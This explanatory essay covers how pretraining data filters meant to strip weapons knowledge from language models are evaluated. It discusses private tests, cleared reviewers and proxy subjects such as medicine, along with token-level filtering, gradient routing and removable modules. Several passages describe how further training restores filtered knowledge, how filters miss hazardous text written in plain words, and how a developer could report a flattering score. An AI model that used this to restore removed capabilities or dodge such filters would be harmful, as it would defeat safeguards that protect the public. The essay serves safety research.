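A private test needs about 1,070 questions, far more than Li and colleagues' 122, to measure a score near 50% to within 3 points either way. At WMDP's cost of about $50 a question, that would be over $50,000. Questions closer to the hazard would probably cost more, because fewer people can write them and every copy needs protection.

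The body also needs a way to test the model without showing the developer its questions. The developer can read questions sent through its own service, but the body can run open-weight models on its own machines. The body also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions, because refusals can lower the score. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI has already given some outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails.

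The body also has to limit how many scores it gives each developer. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the lowest score. Luck alone could make the result look up to about 3 points better on a test with 1,070 questions, and up to about 8 points better on one with 122. The body should therefore decide in advance which version counts.

Li and colleagues objected that the companies' private evaluations covered only a few specific routes to misuse, so a low score did not guarantee safety, and that keeping them private held back research. WMDP's later history supports the second point, because outsiders discovered how often the longest answer is right by reading the questions. A secret test could have the same flaw unnoticed for years. The body that holds it could at least publish how well a model scores when shown only the answer options.

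Running the filter over secret documents would cost less than training a model, and it would measure the filter's recall on the secret content itself, which proxies cannot do. Suppose a food agency keeps 100 real nut recipes secret. The publisher, which may use only seed recipes, sends its classifier to the agency, which reports that the classifier flagged 81 of the 100. The publisher can now estimate recall on nut recipes at 81%, with a margin of about 8 points, without seeing any of them. It can also use the result to improve the filter before training a model.

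The estimate applies only to recipes like those in the locked room. Official weapons documents probably read very differently from forum posts or lecture transcripts, so a filter might catch the documents and miss the posts and transcripts. The agency could have its documents rewritten in several styles, as O'Brien and colleagues did with proxy papers, but that would produce additional hazardous text.

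### Reviewers with clearance

Reviewers allowed to see everything could judge the criteria directly, which can't be done from test scores. They could notice that a category is missing, or that a line in a prompt will cause the filter to flag vaccine research.

METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a review of this general kind, though it covered OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss and not the filter. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the rest. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One concerned ProtocolQA, the test on altered laboratory protocols, because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and reran all the models.

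This is encouraging, because the reviewers improved the work before the public saw it. But they could only recommend changes, and OpenAI decided which to make. A review of secret criteria would be harder for the public to judge, since the reviewers might have to keep their objections and the company's replies secret.

If one in 10,000 of the documents that pass the filter is hazardous, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 chosen at random for a 95% chance of finding one. They could instead start with the documents that scored just under the classifier threshold. If all the missed documents were among the 1% of passing documents with the highest scores, one in 100 of that group would be hazardous, and reviewers would have to read only about 300 for the same chance.

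The shortcut of starting from the classifier's scores finds only near misses. A page that explains something dangerous in everyday words may score close to zero, and reviewers who take the shortcut will never reach it. They would do better to spend part of their time ignoring the scores and searching the documents that passed the filter, using knowledge the classifier doesn't have.

For nuclear weapons, the government decides who has clearance to review and what reviewers may say. Anthropic plans to share its approach to the nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers can work with the NNSA in the same way. If many do, the agency's few specialists will limit how much review can be done.

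### A public proxy with private criteria

A developer can also filter by private criteria and publish results on a public proxy. O'Brien and colleagues come close to this by redacting their prompts and publishing their WMDP scores. This arrangement is the easiest to adopt, and it lets outsiders repeat the measurements, compare developers and find flaws in the test.

Its weakness is that the public score doesn't directly measure the private criteria. A filter with excellent private criteria might get the same score as one with almost none beyond WMDP's topics. Someone therefore has to check the private criteria against the public proxy at least once, and again after any large change. Li and colleagues tried to do this for WMDP with their 122 questions.

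A cryptographic fingerprint would make such a check more trustworthy. This is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different code. A developer could publish the fingerprint of its criteria on the day it starts filtering. A reviewer who sees the criteria a year later could then confirm that nobody had rewritten them after a bad result. Publishing a fingerprint takes very little work, but it proves only that the criteria are unchanged, not that they are any good.

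The strongest design would test the filter on a public proxy, which everyone can access, and occasionally on secret documents, which provide the only direct measure of recall on the hazard. Testing on secret documents is most practical for nuclear weapons, where a government already holds and guards them. In biology, much of the sensitive knowledge is scattered through published papers, so a trusted body would first have to collect the most dangerous parts in one place.

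An attacker could also train a filtered model on that collection to try to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with their own filtered models, using the forget corpus. They expect that a lack of good data may become the main obstacle to such an attack, and that a truly hazardous collection would be harder to build than WMDP. A biology body that built one to test filters would have to guard it as the best available data for undoing them.

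## Can a harmless subject stand in for weapons knowledge in filtering research?

Researchers can test how well filtering works by removing a whole harmless subject, such as medicine, from a model. They can publish everything they did because medical textbooks, unlike a collection of dangerous documents, don't need guarding. They don't claim that the subject is dangerous, or that a model ignorant of it would also be ignorant of weapons. The subject only has to be about as hard to remove as the real hazard. Test questions have a different requirement, since questions about yeast are useful only if models that know more about yeast also tend to know more about dangerous organisms.

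In an early example, Li and colleagues published three practice sets for unlearning alongside WMDP, on economics, law and physics. For each subject, they collected openly licensed textbooks as the text to forget and named a neighbouring subject that the model should keep. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. The last column gives the share of its above-chance performance that the model kept on the neighbouring subject.

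| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Neighbour to keep | Accuracy on the neighbour | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 79% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 44% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 26% |

The procedure brought accuracy on all three subjects close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the damage to related subjects varied greatly. The method would have looked precise if tested only on economics and crude if tested only on law. The tests of econometrics and jurisprudence have only about a hundred questions each, so the shares are rough, but the difference between the two is too large to be due to chance.

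### Removing medicine word by word

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, is the most detailed study of this kind. Rathi and Radford wanted models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. They chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to training on a public selection of educational web pages.

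They still had to define medicine, and took the definition mostly from the topics of the medical exams they later used as tests. It included virology, immunology and human physiology but excluded public health, epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy.

The filters described so far remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead removed tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes one at a time. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

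If a 1,000-word article on Christmas baking has 100 words about marzipan, a document filter must either lose the 900 harmless words or keep the 100 about marzipan, while a token filter can remove the 100 and keep the rest. Much of the web is mixed like this. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a good deal of medical text was in documents that a document filter would keep.

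To compare token filters and document filters fairly, researchers trained models on text from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the two kinds of filter reduced the models' knowledge of medicine equally, the token filter consistently did less damage to their knowledge of biology.

### Where the labels came from

Nobody had a large collection of text with each medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to label one in three steps. This program learns thousands of features and represents a language model's internal activity on each token as a combination of just a few of them. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, such as health or a particular drug.

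1. They took a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. One Claude model described what each feature responds to, and another decided which descriptions were medical. After they dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the feature's average).
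3. They marked any token next to a medical one if at least one medical feature responded to it at all, and repeated this until nothing changed.

Requiring two features reduces false alarms, because some broad health features also respond to biochemistry words. The last step captures phrases. In a nut recipe, the second step might mark "almonds", and the last step would then add "toast the" if both words weakly activated a nut feature.

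Running Gemma and the autoencoder over all the training text would have taken too much compute. The two researchers therefore used them to label 128,000 documents, then trained a classifier that needs less compute on 8.2 million tokens from those documents, half of them medical. The classifier uses two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the meaning of a word like "virus" can depend on the words before or after it. A simple formula turns the models' combined internal activity into a score for each token.

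This classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, the larger model that O'Brien and colleagues built their classifier on, reached 0.812 on the same task. The small models did better partly because half of their training text came from medical papers. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, not with a doctor's.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts a text, and converted it into a compute slowdown:

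slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text.

For the largest models, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

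It is safer to read the result as "thousands" than to rely on the exact figure. Compute usually grows with the square of model size when developers increase the training text in step with the model. If it did so here, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, and the comparison depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one in the series.

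The figure also does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times the compute to restore the knowledge. Token filtering was much harder to undo than unlearning, but by a far smaller factor. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models further on medical papers. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-filtered one needed about 13 times as much text as a model treated with Li and colleagues' unlearning method.

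A growing slowdown also doesn't mean that larger filtered models are worse at the filtered subject. Suppose a filtered model trained with 100 units of compute has a slowdown of 10, so it matches an unfiltered model trained with 10 units. If a filtered model trained with 10,000 units has a slowdown of 100, it matches an unfiltered model trained with 100 units, so it is better than the smaller filtered model. The filtered models in this study improved on medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

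The other tests are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model's answer included the claim that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat". Scores in subjects far from medicine did not noticeably drop, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

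### When the labels are wrong

The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its verdicts at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and the flip rate is r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

With a = 0.89, flipping one verdict in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and further increases had less additional effect.

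A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the developer lowers the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the medicine along with a lot of harmless text, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. The study's claim that filtering can withstand noisy labels depends on accepting this loss of harmless text, but the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

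Classifiers trained on coarse labels, which covered whole sentences or documents, were only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens than classifiers trained on labels for single tokens. This is encouraging for filtering weapons knowledge, where an expert might have time to label a page but not each word on it.

### Confining biology to removable parameters

Removable modules, such as the virology one mentioned earlier, are another way to cope with wrong labels. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the underlying method of controlling which parameters each piece of text may change. In a talk of the same name, a researcher who supervised the work uses trees as an example. Training on words like "tree" and "forest" would update only a few chosen parameters, so that knowledge of trees collects there.

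In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied an improved version to biology. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and labelled each article with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of 4,096 units in one component.

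Training on biology articles updated only the reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the team switched the reserved parameters off so the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. After training, the team set the reserved parameters to zero.

They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any level of general knowledge, the model with deleted parameters was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model did. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

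| Method | Further training needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' unlearning | 50 steps |
| Weak filter | 325 steps |
| Strict filter | 350 steps |
| Deleted parameters | 350 steps |

The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved parameters specialise in biology, training on an unlabelled biology passage mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with an even simpler stand-in, removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left about 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total, the remaining parameters learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

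Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so they measured only loss. They also think that biology, their stand-in for hazardous text, is probably more common in Wikipedia than hazardous text is in real training data.

### From children's stories to virology

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether results from a harmless subject carry over. Roland and colleagues tested one method first on children's stories and then on scientific text with both good and harmful uses. Like Shilov and colleagues, they trained a removable part of the model on chosen text, but they built a separate module for each subject.

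In the first experiment, the removable subjects were four of 48 story topics, including alien encounters. In the second, they were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each of these four subjects made up about 0.25% of the training text.

In both experiments, deleting a module had almost the same effect as filtering the subject out from the beginning, and both methods held up well when the researchers trained the models further on the missing subject. An unlearning method applied after training did not hold up well. On the stories, the unlearned model rose from 84% to 98% after a little further training, on the team's scale where 100% means as good as an ordinary model.

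A finer comparison, between two methods, gave different results on the stories and the scientific subjects. The team also tested LoRA, which adds small trainable parts to a model that has already learned from filtered text. On the stories, LoRA preserved general ability clearly less well than the modules (84% against 94%), but on the scientific subjects the two were about equal. The models in the second experiment were also much larger, so the change of subject may not be the reason. Either way, anyone who had chosen between the two methods based on the stories would have relied on a difference that the second experiment did not reproduce.

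Filtering did become more effective with scale, much as Rathi and Radford had found with medicine. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered ones fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects. In their blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms.

They also removed half of the labels at random. Filtering then left the model at 85% on the missing subjects, and the modules left it at 60%. But a weapons definition with a missing category would cause mistakes that follow a pattern, which the team lists as an open question.

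Even this second experiment relied on the archives' own categories rather than a weapons definition. It counted papers from a biomedical library as virology and papers filed under certain headings in a public archive as cybersecurity, so the researchers did not need to ask which papers were dangerous.

### How weapons knowledge differs

| | Spanish | Biology in Wikipedia | Medicine | Weapons knowledge |
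|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | More than half | 3.7% | 18% of documents | Unknown, probably tiny |
| Boundary | A different language | One topic label per article | A list of exam topics | Disputed and partly secret |
| Overlap with knowledge to keep | Slight | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology, public health | Vaccines, virology, disease monitoring |
| People who can check a label | Anyone who reads Spanish | Most biology graduates | Any doctor | A few specialists, some bound by secrecy |

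A filter's precision depends on how common the subject is. The classifier in the earlier example had a precision of only about 2.3% when one document in 1,000 was harmful. On a subject as common as medicine, at 18% of documents, its precision would be 84%. The damage to harmless text in a study that filters out medicine is therefore a poor guide to the damage a weapons filter would do.

Filtering also looks more powerful when the subject is common. An ordinary model learns a lot of medicine from 18% of its documents, so filtering can remove a lot. If hazardous text is very rare, a small ordinary model may hardly learn it, and no filter could then produce a large slowdown. It matters more whether a large model could learn something dangerous from the few documents the filter misses. Average loss on medical text is a poor measure of this, because a filtered model could do worse than an ordinary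 one on nearly every page and still have memorised one complete set of instructions.

Overlap is the hardest of the four to imitate. The results for economics and law show that the loss caused by removal can vary severalfold with overlap, even with the same method and model. Medicine is a better choice than economics here because it blends into biology much as hazardous virology blends into ordinary virology. Roland and colleagues warn that when two abilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

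### The method and the boundary

Some conclusions about filtering methods don't depend much on the subject. If dangerous sentences sit inside harmless documents, removing only those sentences will lose less harmless text than removing the documents. Filtering from the beginning should also work better than starting late. Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of the way through training made their filter about ten times less effective. Filtered models have resisted further training better than models put through unlearning in medicine, general biology and children's stories, and in O'Brien and colleagues' work on hazardous biology. A developer of a weapons filter can reasonably rely on that pattern, though not on the exact figures.

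None of this helps to decide what a weapons filter should remove. Rathi and Radford put virology inside medicine and epidemiology outside it, and they could have done the reverse without making anyone less safe. For a weapons filter, the same choice would determine which knowledge a public model has. Token filtering makes the choice harder because each word in a dangerous procedure may be ordinary on its own. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for words related to medical knowledge, which are not always the words that give a model medical ability.

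There are still good reasons to work on harmless subjects. The training text is public and all three teams have released code, so anyone with enough computers can repeat the experiments. Rathi and Radford could print passages with the medical words highlighted, including one about edible vaccines and one about the mould on soft cheese, so readers can judge the labels, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had to black out the equivalent parts of their prompts. Researchers can also publish exactly how they attacked their own filtered models. Small teams can take part because a model too small to give useful answers about weapons can still answer some medical questions.

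The argument against using a harmless subject such as medicine is that it makes progress on the part of the problem that is already easiest to measure. The labels in a medical experiment describe the target itself, while those in a weapons filter describe a proxy, and the results don't show how far the proxy is from the target. Researchers could spend years raising F1 scores on medicine without learning whether the proxies used for weapons are any good.

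A harmless subject could help with that too, if researchers recreated the gap. One team could choose infectious disease as the pretend hazard and write a private test on it. Another could build the filter using only labelled papers on veterinary medicine, without seeing the test or any papers on human infections. The first team would then measure how much knowledge of human infections the filtered model had lost, and could publish both the test and the filter in full. None of the three studies tried this. One such experiment would show little, because the result would depend on how closely the two subjects are related. A series could compare precursors, neighbours and components as proxies and measure how often the inference from each one fails.
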